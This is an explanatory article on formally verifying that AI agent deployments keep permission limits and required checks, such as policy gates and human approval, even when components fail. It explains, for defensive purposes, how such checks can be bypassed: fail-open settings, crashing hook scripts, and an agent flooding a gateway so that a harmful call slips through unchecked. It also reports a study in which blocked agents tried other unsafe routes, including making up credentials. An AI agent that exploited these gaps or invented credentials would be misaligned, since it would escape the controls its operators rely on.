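# Formal verification of AI agents' permissions and required intermediaries when components fail

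## What does it mean to verify an AI agent's deployment?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a generative AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or moving money, and other software carries them out. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a system meets a precise requirement in every case the requirement covers, not just the cases someone tested. Engineers have used it for decades on computer chips, communication protocols and operating systems.

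AI agents are hard to verify formally because nobody can say in advance what a language model will output. One way around this is to verify the limits on what the agent may do and the checks its actions must go through before they take effect, rather than the model itself. But those checks depend on software, machines and people, any of which may be unavailable when a request arrives. The verification therefore has to show that the limits hold even when some of them are.

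### The parts of a deployment

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The model only produces text. At each step, the scaffolding gives the model a list of available tools, and the model writes a structured request, such as the name of a refund tool with an order number and an amount. The scaffolding then executes the request and includes the result in the model's next input.

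To execute anything, the program needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens a service uses to recognise a caller. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the program holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may be four different parties. An agent with a valid credential can therefore perform an operation that the user had no right to request. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

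Many deployments also place intermediaries between the agent and its tools. A gateway receives the agent's tool calls and forwards or refuses them, a policy check compares a call with written rules, and a human approver reviews the most important calls. The deployment consists of the model and the software, credentials, tools and intermediaries through which it acts.

"The model declines to issue refunds above $500" is a claim about the model's behaviour, and the evidence for it comes from trials, usually as a rate. "No refund above $500 goes out, whatever the model outputs" is a claim about the deployment, and it can be true even if the model repeatedly tries to issue such refunds. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, argues for relying on the second kind of claim. It reasons that a model can affect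 the outside world only through the program that calls the tools, so the controls belong at that boundary, and the designer should treat the model as an untrusted actor. Safety training and standing instructions can both fail under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the model reads. AWS sells the gateway that the post recommends, which is a reason for some caution, but Surapani and colleagues reached much the same view after reviewing 89 sources.

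NIST lists prompt engineering, along with tool restrictions, as a system-level control, while AWS counts the system prompt among controls on the model. AWS's placement is more useful for verification, because a prompt changes what the model is likely to output but not what that output can cause.

A single tool call can include both inputs the model controls and inputs it doesn't. In one of AWS's examples, a discount depends on the customer's tier and the quantity ordered. The tier comes from the user's login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model fills in the quantity. Anyone verifying this deployment would take the tier as given and allow the quantity to be any value.

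### A refund agent

For example, suppose an online shop runs an agent that talks to customers and issues refunds. The agent sends each refund call to a main gateway, which passes it to a policy check that applies the shop's refund rules. A call that satisfies the rules enters an approval queue, where an employee accepts or rejects it. Accepted calls go to a payment service, which transfers the money. A backup gateway takes over only when the main one is down.

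The two gateways differ in how they treat the policy check. When the check is down, the main gateway refuses calls (it fails closed, in engineers' terms). The shop's staff configured the backup earlier, and it skips the check altogether and sends calls straight to the approval queue. The two routes are:

- agent → main gateway → policy check → approval queue → payment service
- agent → backup gateway → approval queue → payment service

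The shop wants no refund to exceed $500 (Constraint A) and every refund to pass the policy check (Constraint B).

### Two kinds of constraint

A run is one possible sequence of events from start to finish. A constraint is a statement about the deployment that must hold in every run, whatever the model outputs. A and B are different kinds of constraints.

Constraint A concerns permissions. A permission is a rule that specifies which actions an agent may take, on what, and under which conditions. The corresponding constraint has the form "the agent can never do X". AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example of a permission written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for permissions. The rule allows only a user named John to process refunds, and only below a set amount. Cedar denies any action that no rule allows.

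Constraint B, "every Y passes through Z", means that every action of kind Y must pass through a component Z, the required intermediary, before it takes effect. A route that lets a Y take effect without passing through Z is a bypass path, and the absence of such paths has long been called complete mediation in computer security. The constraint covers only the route, not the quality of Z's decisions. For example, *Agenra* (2026), an agent authorization monitor with a mathematically proved core, checks that a reviewer's approval exists and that the agent has not already used it, but the proof does not cover whether the reviewer judged correctly.

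Both kinds appear in a definition that Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, give for agents that operate computer networks. They describe each level of autonomy $k$ as a triple,

$$\mathcal{A}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}},\ \mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}},\ \mathcal{G}_k),$$

where the first two entries are the tools the agent may use to read and to change things, and $\mathcal{G}_k$ is a set of "nonbypassable gates" such as policy checks and approvals. The word "nonbypassable" carries a lot of weight there. Writing it into a definition does not make it true of any particular installation, and somebody has to check.

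Permissions depend on that check too, because a limit enforced by one component is only as reliable as the guarantee that actions pass through that component. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that the service intercepts and evaluates every agent action "through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway". This covers only calls that arrive at the gateway. If the agent's program also holds a key that works directly at the payment service, the gateway never checks calls made with that key against its rules.

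Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, makes the two constraints exact. Let $r$ stand for any refund and let $\mathbf{G}$ mean "at every moment of the run". Then

$$A:\ \mathbf{G}\,(\text{paid}(r) \rightarrow \text{amount}(r) \le 500)$$

$$B:\ \mathbf{G}\,(\text{paid}(r) \rightarrow \text{checked}(r))$$

Here $\text{checked}(r)$ becomes true when the policy check approves refund $r$, and it stays true afterwards. The second line therefore rules out the shop paying a refund before the check has approved it.

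### Testing and proof

The obvious way to find out whether a constraint holds is to test it. A tester sends the agent a few hundred awkward requests, switches off a component or two, and checks which payments go through. This finds real faults in the real system, but it doesn't show whether the constraint holds in the cases the tester left out.

In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test a multiplier exhaustively. His university had a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were $2^{54}$ possible multiplications. At $2^{14}$ per second, trying each of them once would have taken about 30,000 years. Any practical test would cover a negligible fraction of them and could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and that we should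 instead reason from the mechanism's internal structure. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* (1972), he argued that only a convincing proof of correctness significantly raises confidence in a program.

The claim that testing can't show the absence of bugs is slightly too strong. Hillel Wayne, a writer on formal methods, notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that when there are few possible inputs, trying them all is a proof. One can also divide a large set of inputs into classes, prove that all members of each class behave alike, and then test one from each. Wayne's more serious objection is about effort. A little testing may turn up a real bug, while a little proving often yields nothing or a false warning. This objection applies less to methods in which a machine searches for failures and reports any concrete one it finds than to proofs that people must construct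 by hand.

The best known of these methods is model checking, which Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe in *Model Checking* (2009). An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with the possible steps between them, and writes the requirement in temporal logic. (The "model" is this description, not a language model.) A program then searches all the states. If the requirement fails, most such programs produce a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in the violation, which Clarke and colleagues consider invaluable for debugging. The main obstacle is the number of states. A system of $n$ components with $m$ states each may have $m^n$ states, so ten components with five states each may have almost ten million. Much of the field's research has been on ways to avoid visiting each state individually.

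An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver works on formulas rather than sequences of steps. It either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. To prove a statement, a user gives the solver the statement's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the statement holds for every value. Otherwise, the values the solver finds are a counterexample, as Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner explain in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*.

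The Cedar refund rule shows how a solver can catch an error that testing misses. AWS states the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but the condition in the rule is `amount < 500`. A tester who tries $20, $499 and $600 sees nothing wrong. A solver that looks for an amount on which the two conditions disagree returns 500. This error doesn't compromise safety, since the rule refuses a refund it should allow, but the opposite error would be just as easy to make and just as hard to find by sampling.

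Proof assistants such as Lean cover requirements that are too general or too intricate for automatic search. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and the assistant checks every step. De Moura, who had earlier created the solver Z3, began Lean in 2013, after minor edits to code had been found to break solver proofs of whole programs, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). People have used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, but the work has been laborious. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the software company Galois calls these proofs slow and error-prone even for experts, and reports with some surprise that an AI coding agent could complete many of the complex steps by itself.

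All three methods share a limitation that Wayne describes: they prove that a system conforms to its specification, not that it is correct. If the shop actually wanted no *customer* to receive more than $500 in total, the agent could still pay the same customer $400 three times, even with a flawless proof of constraint A.

### The goal as a formula

Let $D$ be a description of the deployment and $\varphi$ a constraint such as A or B. A failure scenario $F$ is one particular set of components that are down or faulty at the same time, and $D_F$ is the deployment with those components in that condition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of scenarios that the guarantee has to cover. The goal is then

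$$\forall F \in \mathcal{F}:\quad D_F \models \varphi$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", so $D_F$ satisfies the constraint if every run of $D_F$ meets it. The claim is that this holds for every failure scenario $F$ in the allowed set $\mathcal{F}$. A common choice for $\mathcal{F}$ is every scenario with at most $k$ simultaneous failures, where $k$ is the failure budget. The set normally includes the empty scenario, in which everything works. A single run that violates the constraint in any allowed scenario refutes the claim, so a counterexample specifies which components were down and what happened next.

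"Every run" includes every possible output of the model, which is a stronger requirement than the literature on agents usually sets. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines verification as checking that a plan, one finite sequence of actions produced by the agent, satisfies a property. It also warns that exhaustive search over an open-ended agent is infeasible, because a language model picks each fragment of text from roughly 100,000 options.

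For claims about the deployment, though, the model's text matters only once it becomes a tool call. The verifier can replace the model with a stand-in that may issue any call at any moment, and can often keep the search manageable by grouping the calls into a few classes, such as refunds above the limit and refunds within it. The check is less precise as a result, because it may report a violation that the actual model would hardly ever produce. Reporting too many violations seems better than missing some when one has decided not to trust the model.

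The formula expresses a safety goal in the technical sense, which Clarke and colleagues describe as "nothing bad happens". A gateway that refuses every call satisfies constraints A and B in every failure scenario, and so does a shop that has disconnected its payment service. Liveness is the complementary requirement that something good eventually happens, in this case that a customer with a valid claim gets the money.

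Blocking unsafe actions does not by itself ensure that an agent completes its tasks safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues report that on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Refusals were part of the problem, but blocked agents also tried other unsafe routes, such as making up credentials. This is a single study, and the size of the effect may well differ for other agents.

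Usefulness is also harder to guarantee in principle. Constraint A can hold whatever the model outputs, because the rest of the deployment can stop a bad refund. But no arrangement of gateways can make a good refund happen if the model never requests it. A shop that also wants good refunds to go through has to state that requirement separately and base it on some assumption about how the model behaves.

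## What can fail, and what happens to a safeguard when it does?

The goal $\forall F \in \mathcal{F}: D_F \models \varphi$ covers a set of failure scenarios $\mathcal{F}$. Whoever specifies this set needs to know how each component can fail and what happens to an action that is waiting for the component when it fails. What happens to the action often depends on one configuration setting, which is easy to overlook while everything works.

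### Seven kinds of failure

Suppose a refund call has reached the shop's main gateway, which has passed it to the policy check and is waiting for a decision.

| Failure | Example | What happens to the waiting refund |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The check's process stops | No decision arrives, so the gateway's failure setting applies |
| Timeout | The check takes longer to reply than the gateway waits | The failure setting applies, and the late decision has no effect |
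| Overload | Calls arrive faster than the check can process them | Some calls get a decision in time, and the failure setting applies to the rest |
| Network partition | The gateway and the check both run but can't exchange messages | The failure setting applies; if the main gateway has also lost contact with the backup, the backup may take over needlessly |
| Stale configuration or credentials | The check uses last month's rules, or the gateway's certificate has expired | Old rules give an ordinary-looking decision; an expired certificate causes an error, and the failure setting applies |
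| Wrong failover settings | Traffic moves to a backup with different settings | The refund takes the backup's route, which may leave out the check |
| Common-cause failure | One power cut stops both the check and the main gateway | The outcome depends on which components still run and how they treat the missing ones |

Crashes, timeouts, overload and partitions all prevent a decision from reaching the gateway in time, so a verifier can often treat them as one condition and check what the gateway does when it occurs. Payments need more care, because a payment service that missed its deadline may already have sent the money, and a second attempt could send it again.

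Whether a slow check counts as failed depends on a timeout setting. Envoy is a proxy, a program that relays network requests, and it can ask an outside service whether to allow each one. Envoy's *External Authorization* gives a default timeout of 200 milliseconds. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, can also consult outside checks before it accepts a change to the cluster, and Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives a default of ten seconds. A check that needs one second to decide would therefore time out under Envoy's default but not under Kubernetes'.

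Overload deserves more attention than other failures because the agent, or someone manipulating it, can cause it. Firewalls already have this problem. *Demystifying the Dark Side of the Middle* (Potharaju and Jain, 2013) cites a 2011 survey of 1,000 organisations in which 36% reported a firewall failing under a flood of traffic aimed at applications, and 42% under a flood aimed at the network. If a gateway lets calls through when its check is too slow, an agent that sends thousands of harmless calls could get a harmful one past the check. The failure scenarios therefore have to include failures that the agent's own calls can trigger.

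A policy engine can also miss its deadline without being attacked. Styra, a company that sells policy software, warns in its documentation that an inefficient rule, or one that has to contact another service, can cause this. A failure elsewhere can also create a burst of work for the engine. When machines go down, a Kubernetes cluster updates the status of every program on them, and the engine may have to check those updates.

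Stale rules are harder to handle because nothing reports an error. If the shop lowers its limit from $500 to $300 but the check still has the old rules, it promptly approves a $400 refund. No failure setting applies because the gateway detects no failure. A guard model that misjudges a request creates the same difficulty. Even a normal update doesn't take effect immediately, as Kubernetes takes a few seconds to apply a new check.

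### Failing open and failing closed

When no decision arrives, a safeguard that fails closed refuses the action, and one that fails open lets it through unchecked. Only a safeguard that fails closed satisfies constraint B, which requires every refund to pass the policy check. Failing open is still common, for sensible reasons.

The Kubernetes setting is called `failurePolicy`, and its two values are `Fail` and `Ignore`. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that the default is `Fail`, so the cluster rejects a request if the check times out or hits an error, even if the request complies with every rule. The guide therefore recommends a different setting for checks that modify requests, for instance by filling in missing values. These should fail open, and a later check should validate the final result. The shop could do the same with a component that adds order details to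 refund calls, as long as the policy check comes afterwards and fails closed.

A particular installation may not follow its platform's default. Gatekeeper, a policy checker for Kubernetes from the Open Policy Agent project, sets `failurePolicy` to `Ignore` in version 3.17. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* states that the cluster does not enforce Gatekeeper's rules while Gatekeeper is down or unreachable. A later audit is supposed to find any violations admitted during that time. Relying on an audit is reasonable for a badly configured program, which an operator can remove, but much less so for a refund, because the customer already has the money.

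Portal's *Fail-closed semantics*, from the documentation of a small Kubernetes project, argues that checks should fail closed by default. A check that fails open can be missing for months before anyone notices, but one that fails closed stops people's work within minutes, so they repair it. Failing closed also makes everything behind the check depend on it, and Portal requires at least two copies when it runs in this mode.

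Envoy's setting is `failure_mode_allow`. It is off by default, according to the interface documentation on pkg.go.dev, so Envoy refuses requests when an error occurs. Envoy's *Authorization service (proto)* specifies that turning it on lets requests through when the authorization service is unavailable or reports an internal error. Envoy counts the requests it lets through this way separately. An operator who intends to fail closed should expect that count to stay at zero, and it is easy to monitor.

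In agent software, checks may fail open by default, meaning that an action goes ahead when the check breaks. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has "hooks", which are commands or service calls that run at fixed points, such as before each tool call, and can block the call. But if a hook relies on a tool from another server, and that server is not connected or the tool returns an error, execution continues. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation, a hook that runs a command blocks the call by exiting with code 2, while any other error code lets execution continue. A Python script normally exits with code 1 when it crashes, so a hook written to stop dangerous commands could pass thorough testing and still let them through if a bug later crashes it.

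Claude Code's permission system still applies to the call, and Anthropic advises using that system rather than a hook for hard limits. The unofficial guide claude.nagdy.me also describes what seems to be a newer option, an `onFailure` setting that makes a failed command or web hook block the action. Users have to turn it on themselves.

A verifier has to record the actual setting for every link between components, because the same check can fail closed behind one gateway and open behind another. Actual behaviour may still differ from the setting. In Red Hat's *OCPBUGS 37211*, an unresolved bug report, a customer describes a Kubernetes check whose timeouts caused errors even though `failurePolicy` was set to `Ignore`. That bug wrongly refused requests, but one that let requests through despite a fail-closed setting would invalidate a proof that relied on the setting.

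### How often backups fail too

The usual remedy for an unreliable safeguard is a second copy. Potharaju and Jain studied how well this works for middleboxes, which filter, inspect or redirect traffic between other machines on a network and are the closest older equivalent of an agent's gateway. They collected event logs from July 2010 to July 2012 from a service provider with more than 2,000 middleboxes in over ten data centres, and compared them with repair tickets and traffic records.

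Middleboxes contributed to about 43% of high-severity incidents over four years, although they were only 11% of the devices. *Verifying Reachability in Networks with Mutable Datapaths* (Panda, Lahav and colleagues, 2016) misquotes this figure as a share of the provider's failure incidents in a two-year study. Most of the failures in the two-year logs were intermittent connection problems, with links going up and down, rather than clean crashes, and many lasted only minutes. A model in which each component is either up or down for a whole run would miss a gateway whose check fails for thirty seconds and then recovers.

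The provider mostly installed middleboxes in pairs, a primary and a backup. For load balancers, which spread requests across servers, and for firewalls, this redundancy was ineffective in about 33% of cases. Some backups already had an unrelated problem when the primary failed, and others ran an incompatible software version. In other cases, the switchover failed and left both devices stuck. Often the two devices shared a configuration error because staff had copied the configuration file from one to the other, or they had mismatched keys or expired certificates.

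Both firewalls in a pair were down together in 33% of the study's failure events, far more than chance would produce. Firewalls in the study averaged about 2.1 failures per device per year. If failures were independent, the probability that a firewall's partner would also fail during a day-long repair would be roughly $2.1/365$, or 0.6%. The comparison is rough, since failures cluster on bad devices and some repairs take longer than a day, but these factors are unlikely to account for a fifty-fold difference.

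Redundancy can still help. Both devices in a pair failed in only 1% of events for intrusion detection systems, and never for the devices that provide secure remote access. The data are old and come from one provider's hardware, so the rates probably don't apply to gateways that run as cloud software. The causes plausibly do, because copied configuration files and expired certificates aren't specific to hardware.

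The shop's backup gateway has the opposite fault, since its settings should match the main gateway's but don't. The backup keeps refunds flowing after a crash, as intended, but this breaks constraint B.

### When refusing is dangerous

Failing closed is safe only if nothing bad happens while the system refuses. Refusing a refund usually just makes the customer wait a day. But if a bank's agent freezes stolen cards and its policy check goes down, refusing the freeze lets the thief keep spending. The right behaviour depends on the action, so a single setting for the whole gateway isn't enough.

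A safeguard that blocks requests when it fails can also block its own repair. Open Policy Agent describes a cluster that has lost all its machines, including those running Gatekeeper. If Gatekeeper fails closed, an operator can't add a machine without its approval, and Gatekeeper can't run until a machine is added. The emergency procedure is to delete the configuration that makes the cluster consult Gatekeeper.

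In *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise from iximiuz Labs, a check that fails closed has lost its server, so the cluster rejects every change. The student has to get changes working again, and the exercise does not accept a solution that leaves the check failing closed without a server. One suggested fix is to switch the check to `Ignore`, which makes it fail open. This may well be the right way to rescue a cluster, but it shows that an operator under pressure may change a safeguard from failing closed to failing open. A verification model that treats the setting as fixed will not account for this.

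A more careful approach is to decide in advance which few actions may go ahead without the safeguard. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) does this for robots that follow plans from a language model. An operator signs a mission description listing the permitted actions, objects and places, and a gate rejects any proposed action outside it. The gate fails closed when the mission has expired, when its information about the robot's state is stale, or when its own checking code produces an error.

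A robot that refuses every action could be stuck pressing on someone's arm, so the design also allows a small set of emergency actions, authorised beforehand, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a human for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions on when each may run. If the gate crashes, the robot's controller must not carry out the model's raw command instead. The design also calls for the startup and monitoring software to be configured so that no action can reach the motors without going through the gate.

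In the notation used for the refund agent, the emergency set $E$ turns complete mediation into a weaker constraint:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\text{executed}(a) \wedge a \notin E) \rightarrow \text{checked}(a)\big)$$

Every action in $E$ now needs its own argument that it is acceptable whenever its conditions hold, including when an attacker has deliberately crashed the gate. Even harmless-looking actions can be misused. Chepuri and Srivastava's list of attacks includes false emergencies that tell a robot to stop, wait or return to base. Repeated stops would keep a hospital delivery robot from delivering medicine. This is a reason to keep $E$ small and its conditions strict.

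The emergency policy is a design that has not yet been tested on a robot. The experiments tested attacks on a running gate, and a full robot simulation is left for later work. The proofs also exclude power failure and attacks that overwhelm the gate.

### Which failures to include

The most demanding choice of $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all combinations of failures. With $n$ components, each either up or down, there are $2^n$ scenarios. The refund agent has five components besides the model (two gateways, the policy check, the approval queue and the payment service), so it has 32 scenarios, which a computer can check instantly. A deployment with 40 components has about a trillion.

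A failure budget of $k$ keeps the number manageable. If each component can fail in $f$ different ways, the number of scenarios is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} f^{\,i}$$

If a system has 40 components and at most two can fail, there are 821 possible cases when each component can fail in only one way, including the case where nothing fails. If each can fail in three ways, such as stopping, replying late and using old rules, there are 7,141.

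More failures can make a system safer. If the shop's main gateway is down, refunds skip the policy check, but if the backup is down as well, no refunds go out and constraint B holds again. The verifier therefore has to check scenarios with every number of failures up to $k$, not just those with the most, unless it can prove that some scenarios can't affect the result.

Panda and colleagues, who verify networks that contain middleboxes, give "all single failures" as an example of what an operator might ask for, which is a budget of one failure. Their method also needs a map from each failure condition to the routes that traffic takes afterwards, and an error in that map can make the result wrong. If the shop's staff drew the map from memory and wrongly assumed that the backup gateway consults the policy check, the verification would pass even though the real deployment still had its bypass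 path.

A budget that counts failed components also gives the wrong result when one cause makes several fail. Suppose the shop changes the backup gateway to consult the check, but someone sets the gateway to fail open, so it sends refunds on when the check doesn't respond. Constraint B passes with $k = 1$ because no single component failure lets an unchecked refund out. If the main gateway stops, the backup gets a decision from the check, and if the check stops, the main gateway refuses. But if the main gateway and the check run on the same machine, one crash stops both, and the backup sends refunds on unchecked.

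The remedy is to count causes of failure instead of failed components. The verifier lists groups of components that can fail together, adds each component as a group of its own, and checks every scenario in which at most $k$ groups fail. Open Policy Agent's list of shared causes is a useful start: the same machine, network switch, power supply or rack. Potharaju and Jain's findings suggest adding shared configuration files, certificates and software versions. For agents, one could add a shared model provider if two guard models run on the same service. No list will be complete, and leaving out a group means assuming, without saying so, that its components have no shared cause of failure. Neither a limit on failed components nor a limit on failed groups accounts for how likely each scenario is.

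A refusal never violates constraints like A and B, so it makes sense to check them first under every combination of failures, if there are few enough to try. No deployment can ensure that good refunds go through when every component is down, so that requirement always needs a budget, which the shop sets by deciding how many failures it is willing to pay to withstand.

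## How can a required intermediary be checked across every failure?

Constraint B requires every refund to pass the policy check. In one version of the refund agent, the main gateway fails closed, while the backup gateway calls the check but fails open.

An engineer might choose such a setting deliberately. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) presents rule-based checks that inspect an agent's tool calls before they run. If a check hits an internal error, the surrounding software records the error and lets the call through, so that bugs in the checks don't block legitimate calls.

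### The one scenario that fails

Of the deployment's 32 failure scenarios, one has no failures, five have one failure and ten have two. A failure budget of one therefore covers 6 scenarios, and a budget of two covers 16. The table lists the 6 scenarios with at most one failure and one scenario with two.

| What is down | What happens to a refund | Does constraint B hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The main gateway gets a decision from the check | Yes |
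| Main gateway | The backup takes over and gets a decision from the check | Yes |
| Backup gateway | The main gateway handles the refund as usual | Yes |
| Policy check | The main gateway refuses the refund | Yes |
| Approval queue | The refund gets no further than the queue | Yes |
| Payment service | No money goes out | Yes |
| Main gateway and policy check | The backup gets no decision and forwards the refund unchecked | No |

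The double failure in the last row is the only one of the 32 scenarios that breaks constraint B. An unchecked refund must go through the backup, because the main gateway never forwards one. The backup handles refunds only when it is up and the main gateway is down, and it skips the check only when the check is down. The approval queue and the payment service must both be up for the refund to be paid. These conditions fix the state of all five components, so exactly one scenario meets them.

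In 28 of the 32 scenarios no refund goes out, in three the check approves the refund first, and in one the refund goes out unchecked. A tester who switched off components one at a time, or three or more at once, would miss this last scenario. An employee reviewing the approval queue still sees the unchecked refund, but may well accept it, assuming it has met the shop's rules.

### Trying every scenario

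The most direct way to find the bad scenario is to enumerate every scenario. For each one, a program works out where a refund would go and records whether the refund passed the check before the money went out. The result is exact for the model, and the program reports the scenario that caused any violation.

The total checking time is the number of failure scenarios multiplied by the time each one takes. For $n$ components and at most $k$ failures, where $k$ is small, the number of scenarios grows roughly as $n^k/k!$. A deployment with 100 components has 5,051 scenarios with at most two failures and about 4.1 million with at most four.

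The time per scenario can matter just as much. In a computer network, routers exchange messages to agree on routes, and a simulator has to repeat that exchange for each set of failed links. Gember-Jacobson, Viswanathan and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Control Plane Analysis Using an Abstract Representation*, timed a simulator called Batfish on real data-centre networks. It took between 48 and 131 seconds per scenario, with a median of 92. At the median time, checking every combination of up to three failures among 100 links would take almost six months. The refund agent's routing follows a few fixed rules, so each scenario takes a tiny fraction of a second. For small deployments like this, enumeration is probably the best method to try first.

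A low budget saves time but can miss serious errors. Gember-Jacobson and colleagues give the example of a company that never wants one group of machines, S, to send traffic to another, T. At first, every route from S to T crosses a router that blocks this traffic. Then the company buys a startup and connects the two networks, which creates a new route. While everything works, a router still blocks traffic on the new route, but if two particular links fail together, the traffic bypasses that router and reaches T. As with the refund agent, a check of all single failures would find no problem.

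### Deleting the intermediary

A faster method avoids scenarios altogether. The verifier draws one map with every connection that at least one failure scenario could enable. For the refund agent, these are:

- agent → main gateway
- agent → backup gateway
- main gateway → policy check
- backup gateway → policy check
- backup gateway → approval queue
- policy check → approval queue
- approval queue → payment service

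The verifier then deletes the policy check from the map and tests whether the agent can still reach the payment service. It can, through a bypass path that uses the backup gateway and the approval queue.

The test is fast because a graph search needs to follow each connection only once. A map of 40 components might have a few hundred connections but has about a trillion failure scenarios.

The search also finds every possible violation in the model. If an unchecked refund gets out in some scenario, it follows a path from the agent to the payment service, and the map contains every connection on that path. The path doesn't cross the policy check, so it remains when the check is deleted, and the search will find it. If the search finds no path, constraint B holds in every scenario, with no need for a failure budget.

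Setting the backup to fail closed would remove its connection to the approval queue. The test would then find no path, so constraint B would hold in all 32 scenarios. However, refunds would stop when the main gateway and the check are both down.

The shop can run the same test on the approval queue. Deleting the queue leaves no route to the payment service, so every refund needs an employee's approval no matter which components fail.

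This result depends on the map being complete. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization gateway for AI agents that must be the only path to sensitive tools. It warns that agent software with overlapping built-in tools silently defeats this design, and recommends checking for such tools regularly rather than once at setup. If the refund agent's software came with its own payment tool, the map would need a direct connection from the agent to the payment service.

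The test can also raise false alarms. Suppose the backup could skip the check only while the main gateway was up, perhaps because its designer assumed that the main gateway would already have checked the call. Refunds reach the backup only when the main gateway is down, so no refund could skip the check this way. The search would still report a bypass path, because the map includes both connections if each is possible in some scenario, even if they are never possible in the same one.

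This is still better than missing a real path, but someone has to check whether each flagged path can occur.

### How ARC uses maps of a network

Network engineers use the same test and call a required intermediary a waypoint. Gember-Jacobson and colleagues built the test into a tool called ARC (abstract representation for control planes), which reads routers' configuration files and draws a separate map for each pair of source and destination. The nodes represent the routing programs on each router, and the connections show where traffic could flow based on the information these programs exchange. ARC leaves out a connection if a filter blocks the traffic.

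ARC turns several questions about link failures into questions about its maps. The middle column gives a rough equivalent for the refund agent.

| Network policy | Equivalent for the refund agent | Test on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic from S to T is always blocked | The agent can never reach the payroll system | No path leads from source to destination |
| S can reach T with fewer than $k$ link failures | Refunds keep flowing with fewer than $k$ failures | Separating source from destination takes at least $k$ failures |
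| Two kinds of traffic never share a link | Refund calls and payroll calls never share a connection | The two maps have no connection in common |
| Traffic always crosses a waypoint | Every refund passes the policy check | No path remains after deleting the waypoint |
| A new configuration sends traffic exactly as the old one did | A changed deployment routes refunds as before | The two maps match, including the costs that rank their paths |

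Checking the second policy requires finding a minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose removal separates two points. By Menger's theorem, its size equals the largest number of paths between the points that share no links, and standard algorithms compute it quickly.

For the networks that ARC can model, its maps contain every path that traffic would take under some combination of link failures, and no others. Gember-Jacobson and colleagues prove that there are no others by supposing that every link off a given path in the map has failed. Traffic must then take that path, so any path ARC flags is one that traffic would take under some failures.

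The argument doesn't apply to the refund agent's false alarm, where the connection that skips the check depends on the main gateway, which isn't on the path. Failing everything off the path would therefore disable that connection too. Agent deployments may have many such dependencies, so a simple map may not give a verifier ARC's precision.

Gember-Jacobson and colleagues tested ARC on 314 data-centre networks belonging to a large online service provider. ARC built the maps in at most 12 seconds per network. It then checked the "always blocked" policy in less than half a second for 97% of the networks, covering every pair of source and destination and every combination of link failures. Batfish took at least a thousand times as long to check only single failures. The researchers did not time the waypoint test because they didn't know where the firewalls and similar devices were, but that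 test is the same kind of search with one extra deletion.

### Letting a solver choose the failures

An SMT solver can search for a bad scenario without trying each one separately and without raising the false alarm. Let $m$, $b$, $c$, $q$ and $p$ be true when the main gateway, backup gateway, policy check, approval queue and payment service are up. The engineer writes down how the deployment behaves:

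$$\text{backup\_used} \leftrightarrow \neg m \wedge b$$

$$\text{check\_skipped} \leftrightarrow \text{backup\_used} \wedge \neg c$$

$$\text{paid\_unchecked} \leftrightarrow \text{check\_skipped} \wedge q \wedge p$$

Counting true as 1 and false as 0, the failure budget is

$$(1-m)+(1-b)+(1-c)+(1-q)+(1-p) \le k$$

The engineer then uses the solver to look for values that make $\text{paid\_unchecked}$ true. With $k=1$ there are none, so constraint B holds under any one failure. With $k=2$ the solver returns $m$ and $c$ false and the rest true, which is the double failure in the table. To look for other scenarios, the engineer raises $k$ to 5 and adds a condition that excludes this answer. The solver finds none, which proves that this double failure is the only scenario that makes $\text{paid\_unchecked}$ true.

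In the false-alarm version, the backup skips the check only while the main gateway is up, so the second rule becomes

$$\text{check\_skipped} \leftrightarrow \text{backup\_used} \wedge m$$

Since $\text{backup\_used}$ requires $\neg m$, the condition can never be true, and the solver correctly finds no violation.

The solver can rule out scenarios in groups instead of checking all 32 individually. Once it proves that no unchecked refund can go out while $m$ is true, it can discard the 16 scenarios where $m$ is true. This often works well, but in the worst case a solver may still have to go through a huge number of combinations.

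Network verifiers use the same approach. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) presents one called Minesweeper, which has a "failed" variable for each link. A solver also finds no violation if the engineer's rules contradict each other or accidentally prevent all refunds. The engineer can catch this by first asking the solver for a scenario in which the shop pays a refund properly. If the solver can't find one, finding no violation doesn't show that the design satisfies constraint B.

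### Components that fail together

A solver can also handle the case in which the main gateway and the policy check run on the same machine. Each of them is then up only if its own program works and the machine works:

$$m \leftrightarrow m' \wedge h \qquad c \leftrightarrow c' \wedge h$$

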